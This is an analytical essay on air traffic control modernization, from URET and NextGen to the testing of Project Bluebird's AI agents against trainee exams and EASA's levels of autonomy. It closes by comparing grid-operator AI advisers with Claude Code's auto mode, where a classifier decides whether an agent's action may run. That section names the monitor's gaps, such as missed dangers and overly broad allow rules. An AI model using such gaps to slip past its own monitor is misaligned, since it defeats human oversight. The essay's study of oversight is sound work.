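One piece of AERA survived as the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET), a conflict probe developed by MITRE. Controllers at the Indianapolis and Memphis centers tried out a prototype from the mid-1990s. *Assessing URET Benefits for Airspace Users* (Bolic and Hansen, 2002) describes how URET used flight plans and radar tracks to predict conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, both between aircraft and with restricted airspace.

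This was essentially AERA 1, including the trial planning that the ten controllers had asked for. URET sent nothing to the aircraft. If it failed, the controller went back to judging pilots' requests without it, and the radar display kept working.

URET was part of Free Flight Phase 1, a program in which the FAA gave a limited number of sites several tools that controllers and airlines already supported. GAO described the approach as "build a little, test a little" and put the cost of the whole phase at $633 million. Nextgov's *Change is in the air* (2002) reports that the FAA completed the phase ahead of its end-of-2002 target when it delivered URET to the sixth center in April. The FAA later extended the tool to the other en route centers, where its electronic flight lists began to replace paper strips, something AAS had failed to do.

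The evidence that controllers used URET is better than the evidence of how much it achieved. MITRE tracked daily use, the number of flight-plan changes controllers entered, and the distance flights saved. But URET's predictions depended on up-to-date flight plans, so controllers had a new reason to enter changes. Some of the extra entries may have been shortcuts that controllers would previously have granted by radio without updating the computer.

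As early as February 1998, GAO complained that the FAA had not fully assessed the tool, including how often it gave false warnings or missed conflicts. In 2001 GAO warned that the FAA might decide on the wider rollout before it had enough data to justify it. Starting small let the FAA measure the benefits, but the FAA could still expand the rollout before it had the results.

URET also aimed to do much less than AERA. It could save fuel by helping controllers approve direct routes, but it could not allow the large staff cut the planners wanted, because a controller still made every decision.

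### Britain's Swanwick center

Britain tried to reuse part of AAS. In 1992, National Air Traffic Services (NATS), which controls most traffic over England and Wales, ordered a system from IBM for a new en route center at Swanwick. IBM planned to adapt the ISSS software it was writing for the FAA. NATS expected to open the center in 1996.

Controllers started work there on January 27, 2002, more than five years late, and the center cost about £620 million. The American software was unfinished when NATS ordered it, and two years later the FAA scaled back ISSS, which left NATS dependent on a design that its original customer had largely abandoned. NATS also dealt with three contractors in four years, because IBM sold the business to Loral, which then sold it to Lockheed Martin.

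Software similar to the FAA's was also years late at Swanwick, even though NATS was not subject to the FAA's procurement rules or to the US Congress, so the difficulty of the software must be part of the explanation for the American delays. Government funding and oversight may also explain some of them. The Reason Foundation's *Organization and Innovation in Air Traffic Control* argues that the FAA modernizes slowly because of how the government funds and governs it, and that it tends to please its political overseers instead of its customers.

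On December 12, 2014, a software fault from the 1990s stopped Swanwick's flight-data server. A check in the program used the wrong limit for the number of workstations. A standby server took over, ran the same check and stopped too, and NATS had to restrict traffic over much of England. The standby protected against a failed machine but not against a mistake in the program, because both servers ran the same one. This was one reason the AAS availability target had been so hard to guarantee.

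The automation at Swanwick came later, as a separate project. In 2011 NATS brought iFACTS into full service there. Its tools predict aircraft paths up to 18 minutes ahead, show possible conflicts and let controllers test an instruction before giving it to a pilot. iFACTS also replaced the center's paper strips. The developers wrote it in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada language, and used mathematical proof to rule out certain kinds of programming error. Such a proof can show that a program won't crash by dividing by zero, but it can't show that the program's wind forecast is right.

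iFACTS and URET do much the same job. Two agencies that had both struggled with the software from AAS ended up giving their controllers a conflict probe and a way to test ideas, with the controller still deciding what to do.

### ERAM: a smaller project that was still large

The FAA finally replaced Host's old software with En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM). In 2004 GAO put its cost at $3.6 billion and its completion date at December 2009. The project was still going to plan, but GAO considered it high-risk because the contractor had so much software to write. Programmers were already producing less than expected, and the amount of code needed was growing, as it had with STARS.

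ERAM then had serious problems at its first sites. FLYING's *Nexgens Missing Link* reports that it could not reliably track aircraft or hand them from one controller to another. Controllers could go back to Host when ERAM failed, and at times had to. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) puts the delay at nearly four years and the extra cost at more than $400 million.

The controllers' union blamed ERAM's problems on its absence from the early work. NATCA (2016) quotes its president, Paul Rinaldi: "The lesson from ERAM is that we weren't there on Day 1." The union took part from the beginning when the FAA installed STARS at the 11 busiest radar rooms, and Rinaldi considered that a success. The union has an interest in saying that projects need its members, but GAO also found in 2012 that too little involvement by controllers and others had contributed to delays across the FAA's programs.

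ERAM had a much narrower scope than AAS. It covered only the en route centers, and controllers kept making the decisions. But it replaced the core of every center's computer system, and that core was hard to make small because the FAA couldn't leave out functions that controllers relied on, as it could with an optional tool like URET.

### NextGen

While ERAM was under way, the FAA was also trying to modernize the systems around it. The Next Generation Air Transportation System, or NextGen, began in 2003 as a collection of programs for satellite-based navigation and surveillance, data link, weather information and traffic management. The FAA divided its large purchases into segments and approved one segment at a time.

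Dividing the work into segments did not keep the whole system on schedule. In 2012 GAO reviewed 30 programs that contributed to NextGen. Fifteen were late, by an average of four years, and 11 had exceeded their original cost estimates by a total of $4.2 billion. More than a decade later, GAO's *Air Traffic Control Modernization* still found mixed progress and missed milestones.

The Inspector General's last major assessment came out in 2025, as the FAA prepared to close its NextGen office. It found that the FAA had achieved only about 16 percent of the expected benefits by the end of 2024. AVweb's *NextGen Program Falls Significantly Short Report Finds* quotes its conclusion that NextGen was "delayed, over budget, and less transformational" than planned. A Reuters report, *US Air Traffic Control System Overhaul Struggling*, says that many key programs had slipped to 2030 or later and that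 the FAA had installed upgrades at far fewer sites than it first intended. One of the late programs, the Terminal Flight Data Manager, was meant to bring electronic flight strips to airport towers.

The FAA disagreed that the program was a poor investment. According to AIN's *Report Highlights FAA's Hits and Misses NextGen* (2025), the agency still expected between $36 billion and $63 billion in benefits by 2040 from the $15 billion it had spent. If the 16 percent refers to the same forecast, airlines and passengers had received between $6 billion and $10 billion by the end of 2024, which was less than the FAA had spent. The FAA's case therefore depended on benefits it expected over the following fifteen years.

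Some press accounts say that NextGen cost $36 billion, more than twice the FAA's figure for its spending. The larger number may include what airlines spend on their own aircraft. An earlier audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA's projection of NextGen's benefits had fallen more than $100 billion below the original estimate, partly because that estimate relied on optimistic assumptions.

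NextGen's programs depended on each other, and dividing them into separate purchases did not change that. Data link, for example, is of little use until the ground computers, the radio network and the aircraft can all handle it. Suppose a new service needs four programs and each has an even chance of finishing on time, which is roughly what GAO found in 2012. If the delays are independent, the chance that all four are on time is

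(1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or about 6 percent.

A delay in one program often causes a delay in another, so the true figure could be higher. But the service will still be late if any of the four programs is late.

Nelson, by contrast, thinks the main effect of canceling AAS was to fragment the planned changes and delay them further. He approved of NextGen's overall design but says responsibility for its projects was too scattered. When he worked on terminal systems, he tried and failed to get flight-plan data into them, and controllers were still fetching some of it on paper. AAS would have put en route and terminal control on one system with shared data.

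One drawback of building in smaller pieces is that separate tools won't work as a whole system unless someone is responsible for connecting them. A conflict probe for one center is useful by itself, but AERA 3 was supposed to plan each flight across many sectors and coordinate with flow management.

It's less clear that a single program would have done better. The FAA planned AERA on the assumption that most aircraft would have data link by the early 1990s, but it was still extending data link to its en route centers in the 2020s. An integrated program would have had to wait for data link too. Nelson could reply that the fragmentation caused the delay, but nobody can test this because the FAA never finished the integrated version.

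### What the more successful projects had in common

Budget alone doesn't explain why some projects went well and others didn't. DSR and STARS each started with about $1 billion for equipment, under the same agency and within the same few years. The table compares the American projects on factors that might explain the difference.

| Project | New functions for controllers | When controllers used or reviewed it | What happened if it failed | Result |
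|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Almost none | Their work hardly changed | Existing backup radar system | Worked; old software stayed |
| DSR | Few | FAA worked with them during development | Backup system at each center | On its revised plan |
| URET | One, advisory | Prototype in two centers | Controllers worked without it | First phase finished early |
| STARS | Several, in stages | Raised 98 concerns after the displays existed | Old system remained at most sites | Years late, far fewer systems at first |
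| ERAM | New core for each center | Union absent at the start | Return to Host during the changeover | Nearly four years late |

The projects that met their plans either changed little at a time or added one function that controllers could ignore. Early use by controllers also seems to have helped. Controllers had worked with URET for several years before the FAA paid for the full version. By contrast, controllers who reviewed STARS found problems that Raytheon then had to fix in software it had already finished.

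Being able to go back to the old system kept delays and faults from stopping traffic, which is a good reason to insist on it even if it doesn't save any money. It did not keep a project on time. ERAM had this protection and was still years late.

The table can't show whether advisory software succeeds more often than software that acts by itself, because none of these projects let software separate aircraft without a controller. The success of URET and iFACTS shows that controllers will use good advice, which is consistent with the National Research Council's preference for automation that informs and assists. The council also claimed, more cautiously, that riskier decisions should stay with people, but that claim was never tested in service.

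These features also tend to occur together, because a tool with one function is easier to try out early and to switch off. There are too few projects to work out how much each feature contributed. The successes also seem to have been unusual. Of 16 major FAA systems that GAO examined in 2005, 13 had missed their original targets for cost, schedule or performance.

### The replacement that began in 2025

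In May 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a plan to finish what he called a brand new air traffic control system by the end of 2028. Congress provided $12.5 billion that July. Ewing, writing in FLYING, puts the total cost at $31.5 billion, which left $19 billion for later budgets. In December 2025, the FAA chose Peraton, a defense and technology contractor, to manage the work as its integrator.

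Much of the plan replaces old equipment with newer equipment that does the same job. The FAA wants to swap copper telephone lines for fiber and buy new radios, voice switches and radars. These purchases look more like Host or DSR than like AAS. A new radar can go into service at one site without waiting for the others, and controllers don't have to learn a new way of working.

The difficulty is the pace. In January 2026 the FAA chose two companies, RTX and Indra, to replace up to 612 radars by the middle of 2028. Replacing all of them would mean about 20 a month for 30 months. That is about 16 times as fast as in the 1990s, when the FAA put 38 new long-range radars into service in the 30 months after the first one. The comparison is inexact because the 1990s radars were large installations, many in remote places, while the new program includes smaller radars and has two suppliers.

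Another part of the plan is much closer to AAS. The FAA wants a common automation platform to replace ERAM in the en route centers and STARS in the terminal facilities, and it wants to combine some of those facilities. This would bring back the shared system that Nelson thought the FAA was wrong to give up. As with AAS, the software's design would also be hard to settle until the FAA had decided which facilities to merge.

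The common platform differs from IBM's project in important ways. It would replace two systems that work, so the FAA could keep using them if the new one were late. Its engineers also know in detail what those systems do, whereas IBM's programmers had to write software for functions that nobody had yet defined.

But the schedule would be hard to defend if the FAA held the platform to the same deadline as the radars, which would allow three years. The FAA approved the investment in ERAM in June 2003 and planned to finish in December 2009. It finished nearly four years late, so the work took about a decade, and the platform has to serve the terminal facilities as well.

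An integrator can coordinate suppliers, which was a weakness of NextGen, but the FAA still needs enough in-house expertise to judge the integrator's work. The Reason Foundation argues that the agency has lost much of that expertise and relies too heavily on contractors it has trouble controlling. Even during AAS, the FAA had too few people to follow IBM's work. According to Ewing, the Inspector General advises realistic planning and stronger oversight for the new program, and auditors gave the FAA the same advice about AAS.

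## What must an AI agent show before it is allowed to control traffic?

No air traffic agency has put software into service that separates aircraft without a controller. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe control as still a manual task, supported by tools that point out conflicts and predict flight paths. They consider ARGOS, a Eurocontrol prototype, the closest anyone has come to automating the decisions. It isn't in operation, and it relies on hand-written rules of thumb instead of recent AI methods.

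Researchers are now building AI agents that follow air traffic and choose clearances themselves. Some of these agents learn their behavior from data or practice, so an agency needs different evidence before relying on them.

### Evidence without a complete specification

An engineer could in principle take one requirement for AERA's conflict probe, such as warning of any predicted gap between aircraft below five nautical miles, find the code that implemented it and write a test for it. If the test failed, a programmer could correct that code and recheck whatever depended on it.

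In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually adjusts itself to collect more reward. Engineers write the reward, but the agent learns its behavior in training, so if it turns aircraft the wrong way in one kind of traffic, there is no single line of code to correct. The engineers can retrain it, but this may also change what it does in other traffic, so they have to repeat tests it had already passed.

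In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) writes that engineers specify conventional software by breaking requirements down into smaller ones, but may be unable to describe a learned system's behavior fully this way. It also considers the behavior inseparable from the data and the learning process. A regulator therefore has to ask how the developers chose their data and whether it represents the traffic the system will handle, as well as how the finished program performs.

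The contrast with the 1980s is easy to exaggerate. Elias and Pararas had already warned that nobody could fully specify how an expert system would behave, and Erzberger thought his million-line server was too complex to verify. Tracing code to a specification also shows only that the program meets the specification, and the FAA often hadn't decided what AAS should do.

### A simulated copy of London's airspace

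The most thorough attempt to gather evidence about such agents is Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI. Its simulator reproduces the high-altitude airspace that NATS controls from Swanwick. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) explains how the simulator works.

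The simulator draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including flight plans, radar tracks and controllers' clearances. It can replay a past day or follow live traffic. Researchers pick one or more of the 32 sectors for an agent to control. When an aircraft enters a sector the agent controls, it stops following the recording and responds to the agent, while traffic elsewhere continues as recorded.

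An agent can give 11 kinds of clearance, such as a heading, a climb or a change of speed. It receives a wind forecast, but the wind that moves the aircraft can differ from the forecast and is hidden from the agent. A simple simulated pilot carries out each instruction after a delay, and researchers can make the pilot misunderstand instructions.

Aircraft also vary in how they climb and descend. Two Boeing 737s cleared to descend at the same moment may descend at quite different rates because their weights and their airlines' procedures differ. The simulator generates a plausible descent from patterns in past flights, so an agent can't do well by memorizing exact paths.

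Pepper and colleagues compared the simulator's best single prediction with a week of real traffic. For descending 737-800s, its average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet a minute, against 1,009 for the standard Eurocontrol model. An error of 566 feet a minute lasting two minutes would still put an aircraft about 1,100 feet from its predicted altitude, more than the vertical separation minimum. An agent that relies on such predictions has to leave a wide margin, as AERA would have had to for the wind.

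The team has developed five agents in the simulator. Two of them have taken exams:

- Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers and instructors. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and gets them to cruising altitude sooner.
- Falcon describes each aircraft's plan as a series of points and altitudes. It generates many variations of the plans, keeps the better ones and varies those again, looking for efficient paths that also meet the safety requirements.

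Neither is a learned agent of the kind that worries EASA. Bluebird has also trained agents by reinforcement learning, but they did not take these exams. The project's best evidence is therefore about software whose methods an engineer in the 1980s would have recognized. Hawk in particular loosely resembles AIRPAC, MITRE's expert system.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Mallard, another Bluebird agent, which searches for solutions among a limited number of options. Predefined satellite-guided routes limit those options. If one choice leads to a new conflict, Mallard backs up and tries another. Controllers have reviewed it, but its results are preliminary.

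### The trainee controllers' exam

New NATS controllers take a five-month basic course with about 30 simulated practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Carvell and colleagues adapted this course for machines. The agents could run the practice exercises as often as their developers liked, but the exam exercises stayed hidden, as they do for trainees.

Each exam consisted of three 30-minute runs. An instructor watched each run and wrote a report. A certified assessor used the reports to grade each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and an agent passed only if every skill was satisfactory.

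| Agent and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Hawk's improvement shows the advantage of readable rules. In January, three of its aircraft left the sector at the wrong altitude, and the assessor found that its plans did not always consider the overall situation. The developers changed its logic to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and in August every aircraft left at the agreed altitude.

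The safety grades are more surprising, because the assessors reported no loss of separation for either agent. But controllers must *ensure* separation, which means giving clearances that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction reaches them. Suppose one aircraft has to climb through the altitude of another crossing its path. An agent might predict that they will pass six miles apart and clear the whole climb at once. If the first aircraft climbs more slowly than predicted, they could pass closer than that. Trainee controllers learn to clear it first to 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, and to clear the rest of the climb once the two have passed.

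The assessor counted six cases in which Hawk failed to ensure separation, and one clearance that was plainly unsafe. Neither agent actually lost separation, so a simple count of losses would have given both a perfect score. That count would also be a poor reward for a learning agent, because the agent would get the full reward even when only luck had kept the aircraft apart.

Human grading is also imperfect, because instructors don't always agree. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors score each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), the instructors' agreement was 0.64. This is well above chance, and they were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees. But a borderline agent could still pass with one instructor and fail with another.

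The exam also leaves out much of the job. Agents send their instructions through software, so nobody assesses how they talk to pilots. The agreements with neighboring sectors are fixed in advance. Developers may turn off the simulated wind for an agent that can't handle it. This is also the first exam in a trainee's career, and trainees need more training after it before they can work real traffic.

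Bluebird's members do not claim that their agents are ready for service. Pepper and colleagues write that deployment would require substantial technical and regulatory work beyond the scope of their project. Their formal safety argument covers the accuracy of the simulator but not the agents. In an interview for the industry association CANSO, *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS says that passing or failing the first exams "wasn't the aim". He attributes one agent's failure more to processing power than to its method, because the team had limited how far ahead it could plan so that it would run in real time.

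Pepper and colleagues are more optimistic elsewhere, describing current agents as nearing human proficiency in routine situations and Hawk as close to a passing grade. Hawk is close if we count the skills it has passed. But the skill it has not passed is the one the job exists for, and its grade for that skill did not change between January and August.

The next step is a shadow trial, in which an agent receives live traffic data and issues instructions that are not sent to any aircraft. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) lists this among the project's aims, and Aerospace America reported that NATS planned the experiment for 2026. NATS already uses a version of the simulator to help select applicants who want to become controllers.

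### Language models and learning agents

Language models, such as the ones behind chatbots, are programs trained on large amounts of text. Because controllers work largely by speaking, some researchers have tested whether these models could do the job directly. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models, with five ways of writing their instructions, on realistic exchanges between controllers and pilots.

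The best combination scored 0.31 for similarity to what a human controller had said. The measure, ROUGE-L, runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many words two texts share in the same order, so it's a poor guide to safety. Suppose the human said "climb flight level three three zero". The output "climb flight level three five zero" would score 0.83, even if another aircraft was at that altitude. The output "turn right heading zero nine zero" would score 0.17, even if it resolved the same conflict safely.

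Of the nine models in the study, the largest open one did worst. Giving the models an example transcript made eight of them sound more like the human controller but did not raise their scores from an automated judge. The researchers concluded that the models had picked up the style of controllers' speech without the decisions behind it. All the models did better when given the true record of the conversation instead of their own earlier replies. This suggests that early mistakes led to later ones, which matters in a job where each clearance depends on the last.

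The researchers recommend keeping current models out of the control loop and using them instead to draft routine messages, support training or screen recordings. Stronger models may well do better, but a higher similarity score would not show that they are safe.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) trains language models specifically to keep small drones apart, using examples from a simulator in which every decision follows the rules. The goal is to make them more consistent than general-purpose models. Small drones are an easier place to start because they carry no passengers and there is no existing controller practice to match.

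Language models can also help to test other agents. *AirTrafficGen* (2025) had them write traffic scenarios to given specifications. In one task, a model had to produce traffic with no interactions between aircraft, at five scenario lengths. The random baseline averaged 1.2 to 1.8 interacting pairs per scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, produced none at four of the lengths and an average of 0.1 at the longest. It was less reliable with 30 aircraft, succeeding in one published example and failing in another. Mistakes in this work are much less serious than mistakes in controlling traffic, because ordinary software can check a scenario before anyone uses it.

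Research on reinforcement learning often uses much simpler tasks than a controller's. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026), an agent successfully guided an aircraft to a target while avoiding a no-fly zone. The paper uses saliency maps, which show how strongly each input affected a decision, to explain the agent's choices. But a saliency map that highlights the aircraft's position near the zone doesn't prove that the agent will avoid a zone of a different shape.

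Carvell and colleagues think such simplifications are a major reason fifty years of research have produced so little automation in service. Researchers adapt the problem to their method, so a good result may reveal little about the real job.

### How many hours without a failure?

The Bluebird runs lasted an hour and a half per exam. Statisticians have a simple way to work out what a test without failures can support, called the rule of three. If failures happen independently at an average rate of *r* an hour, the chance of seeing none in *N* hours is

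e^(−*rN*).

This falls to 5 percent when *rN* is about 3. After *N* hours without a failure, one can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below

3 / *N*.

For a test lasting an hour and a half, the upper limit on the failure rate is two an hour, so the count alone could not rule out an agent that lost separation every 40 minutes. The exercises were harder than ordinary traffic, and the instructors learned far more by looking at how the agents kept aircraft apart, but their judgment can't be turned into a failure rate.

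The table shows how many hours would support stronger claims. The simulator runs a single sector at about 50 times real speed. The last column assumes a trial that runs day and night in ten live sectors.

| Claimed rate, per sector | Hours needed without a failure | Time on one simulator | Time in ten live sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 25 days | 4 months |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 7 years | 34 years |
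| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 680 years | 3,400 years |

If 500 sectors each worked 12 hours a day, as in the earlier example of veto mode, one failure per million hours would mean about two failures a year across the country. One failure per 100 million hours would mean one about every 46 years. Which rate is acceptable depends on what counts as a failure, since most losses of separation do not end in a collision.

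Computing power could solve part of the problem, since a thousand copies of the simulator would run 300 million hours in about eight months. But a single failure would raise the limit from 3/*N* to about 4.7/*N*, so the test would have to be more than 50% longer to support the same claim. If the developers then changed the agent, the old hours would, strictly speaking, no longer count, because they came from a different program.

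More simulated hours also can't correct a mistake in the simulator. Pepper and colleagues write that radio failures, cabin decompressions and aircraft entering airspace without permission still have to be set up by hand. If one such event happens every 20,000 hours in a real sector and the agent mishandles one in five, the agent will fail once every 100,000 hours. A simulator that leaves out the event could run for 3 million hours without a failure and support a claim of one failure per million hours, when the real rate is ten times higher.

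Simulator tests also have less obvious gaps. The simulated aircraft behave like those in past traffic, which people controlled. An agent may put aircraft into situations that controllers avoided, so the records contain little data on how aircraft behave in them. Aircraft outside the agent's sector follow recordings and can't react to what it does. The rule of three also requires independent hours, and millions of hours based on the same few weeks of weather and traffic are not independent.

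Live shadow trials remove some of these gaps but add another, because the traffic stops following the agent's plan as soon as the controller's instruction differs from the agent's. The trial can show what the agent would suggest at each moment, but not whether its own sequence of decisions would have worked. Erzberger's team had the same difficulty when it tested TSAFE on recorded incidents.

An independent backup would reduce the testing needed. If an agent fails once in 10,000 hours and a small program like TSAFE catches 99 of every 100 failures, the two together would fail once in a million hours. Supporting that figure by testing them together would take 3 million hours without a failure. Testing them separately would take 30,000 hours without a failure for the agent and about 300 dangerous encounters that the backup resolves every time, although combining the two results makes the overall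 confidence harder to state. Multiplying the two failure rates is wrong, however, if the backup tends to fail when the agent does, for example because both rely on the same faulty radar track.

### What regulators ask for

EASA sorts aviation AI into four levels by how the system and its human user share the work. The last column lists rough matches from earlier air traffic projects, few of which involved AI in the modern sense.

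| EASA level | What the AI does | Comparable example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyzes information without any link to a decision | Processing past traffic data |
| 1 | Helps a person to understand a situation or decide | URET, or a suggested turn |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | AERA in veto mode |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | AERA 3 at its most ambitious |

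For any level, EASA suggests that regulators ask what the system is for, where its limits lie, and whether the tests cover abnormal and extreme conditions. It also suggests they ask how the operator will notice if performance gets worse in service, for example because traffic has changed since the training data was collected. EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and how much people rely on the system. A tool may not need separate approval if someone fully and independently checks its output, but it does if people rely on it without that check.

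A controller who has thirty seconds to object to a clearance has not fully and independently checked it. EASA writes that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. AERA's planners never had a good answer to one of EASA's questions for regulators: "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?"

These are still mostly proposals. In November 2025, EASA responded to the European Union's AI Act by publishing draft specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the specifications prepare the industry for Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that covers Level 3 and reinforcement learning for the first time, and took comments on it until August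 12. Regulators have begun to work out what they would require of an agent like Bluebird's, but developers don't yet have a finished standard to build to.

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. The distinction matters when calculating test hours, because hours collected on one version are weak evidence about the next. Pepper and colleagues group the roadmap with other high-level principles and note that nobody has published detailed standards for machine learning in air traffic management.

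### The FAA's first large AI tool

The FAA has meanwhile adopted AI for flow management, where a mistake is less immediately dangerous. In June 2026 it gave Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract to supply a new data system for its national command center and a planning tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). The FAA's announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), says SMART will predict congestion and coordinate schedules and routes before aircraft depart.

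SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers* (Pope, 2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the command center, which passes them to the facilities concerned. Local managers then decide whether to act. This is Level 1 on EASA's scale, with several people between the software and any aircraft.

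It also automates some of the flow management work that Nelson had found people still doing by hand in the early 2000s.

The FAA began using SMART on September 21, 2026, for flights at Washington's three main airports. On November 10 it announced that it was extending the tool to all 22 en route centers. It reported that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day and a total saving of 30 hours. The figures cover only the rerouted flights, so they don't show whether others were delayed to make room. They also don't measure safety. The software never gives a clearance, but it could still overload a controller by sending too many flights into one sector.

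More than two dozen members of Congress had asked the FAA to pause. In their letter of October 9 (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), they asked how the FAA had tested SMART in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages. They pointed out that federal guidance classes AI in traffic control systems as high-impact, which requires testing before use, an independently reviewed impact assessment and training for operators. They asked whether the FAA had applied this guidance to SMART.

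They also asked what would count as success in the 90-day evaluation that was supposed to come before a national rollout. The FAA announced the rollout on day 50. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the announcement did not address the questions about testing and training. The FAA may have good answers. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that Don Beyer, a congressman from Virginia who had been skeptical, said a conversation with the head of the FAA had eased some of his worries. But a private conversation is not evidence that others can check. GAO made a similar complaint about the rollout of URET in 2001.

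### The controllers' position

NATCA, the American controllers' union, accepts AI for planning but wants people to remain in charge of keeping aircraft apart. Its president, Nick Daniels, calls SMART a preplanning tool and says human controllers remain responsible for separation, according to Particle News' *FAA moves forward with AI planning tool for air traffic*. The government agrees, at least in public. Asked whether AI would replace controllers and manage the airspace, Transportation Secretary Duffy told CBS News "the answer to that is hell no" (Quartz, 2026).

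The main reply to this position, made by Pepper and colleagues, is that traffic is growing, drones and air taxis are arriving, and gradual improvements to existing tools probably won't provide enough capacity. They expect controllers' minute-by-minute decisions to need a "step change in automation". Erzberger made much the same argument about controllers' workload in 2004. NATS, which employs some of the Pepper team, is more careful in public. It says on its *Project Bluebird* page that the agents may in future help and potentially advise controllers.

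The union can reply that no agent has yet qualified for a larger role. Hawk, the best-documented candidate, has not passed the safety part of a trainee's first exam. This argument would no longer be convincing if a later agent passed that exam and the harder ones after it. The argument about accountability would still apply, because someone has to be responsible for a bad clearance.

Keeping controllers responsible also does little for safety unless they understand the tools around them. The lawmakers wrote that, according to several sources, some frontline staff had learned of SMART only days before it started, or not at all. NATCA had similarly complained about being left out of the early work on ERAM. The lawmakers also asked whether controllers could override a SMART recommendation after their own managers had accepted it.

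## Which of these lessons apply to AI agents in other institutions?

Like the FAA with AERA, institutions outside aviation now have to choose which decisions to give to software and which to leave to people. The split differs between two deployments from 2026. At a power-grid operator, AI agents advise the staff who make the decisions. In a programming tool that many companies use, one AI system decides whether another may act.

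### Outage requests on the western power grid

The California Independent System Operator (California ISO) runs most of the state's power grid and oversees reliability for much of the western United States. When a company wants to take a generator or power line out of service, California ISO staff check that the rest of the grid can handle the outage. Until recently, utilities mostly used AI for low-risk jobs such as customer chatbots and forecasting, according to DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last*, a listing for a conference session about the California project.

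Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, describes how the agents work. He is a senior vice president at OATI, the company that built them with California ISO. Staff receive more than 500 new requests for generators and 200 for power lines every day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time. That comes to

40 × 60 / 700 = 3.4 minutes per request.

Each night, one agent analyzes more than 500 of the next day's outages in under eight minutes. It compares them with past outages, checks their effect on the market and flags anything unusual. Another agent answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources. A third watches critical outages and alerts staff if conditions change.

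Reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision. This arrangement is Level 1 on EASA's scale, like URET. If the agents stopped working, reviewers could presumably go back to doing the analysis themselves, though more slowly.

An agent that keeps working but misses a problem is harder to protect against. Khuhro reports that a panel of practitioners advised comparing the AI with established methods, validating it separately for each use and each part of the grid, and keeping people as a second line of defense. He gives no figures for how often the agents miss something or how often reviewers overrule them.

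Suppose the nightly report flags 50 of 500 requests. Reviewers who check only those 50 will save a lot of time but miss any problems in the other 450. Checking a random 5 percent of the 450 would take about 80 minutes a day at the old pace and at least give the operator an estimate of how much the agents miss.

### An automatic check on a programming agent

Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask the user to approve commands and changes to files, which is approval mode in AERA's terms. In its newer "auto mode", a separate AI program called a classifier reviews each action instead. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and to allow the rest.

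Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode. Garner Health had already made it the default for all 550 of its employees.

| | California ISO's agents | Claude Code's auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may decide | Which outages to flag and what to recommend | Whether the agent may carry out an action |
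| Who can stop it | Reviewers, who make every decision | The user, or the company's administrators |
| What happens if it can't proceed | Reviewers presumably work without it | After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user approves actions again |
| What happens if it misses a danger | A reviewer may notice | The action goes ahead |

### Granting authority one function at a time

Only one part of AERA, an advisory function, reached controllers, and the grid operators are taking a similar approach. California ISO started with low-risk help for its staff and is moving towards agents built around its own data and procedures. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory describe GridMind, their agent for power systems, as a co-pilot for operators. Vikas Singhvi of the Electric Power Research Institute distinguishes automating reports and technical studies from helping operators decide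 what to do. Khuhro writes that people who confuse the two are often disappointed.

But granting functions separately limits an agent only if each function is as narrow as it looks. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Anthropic found that many of these rules let any program in a language such as Python run. Such a rule allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data to a stranger. Auto mode therefore ignores these broad rules.

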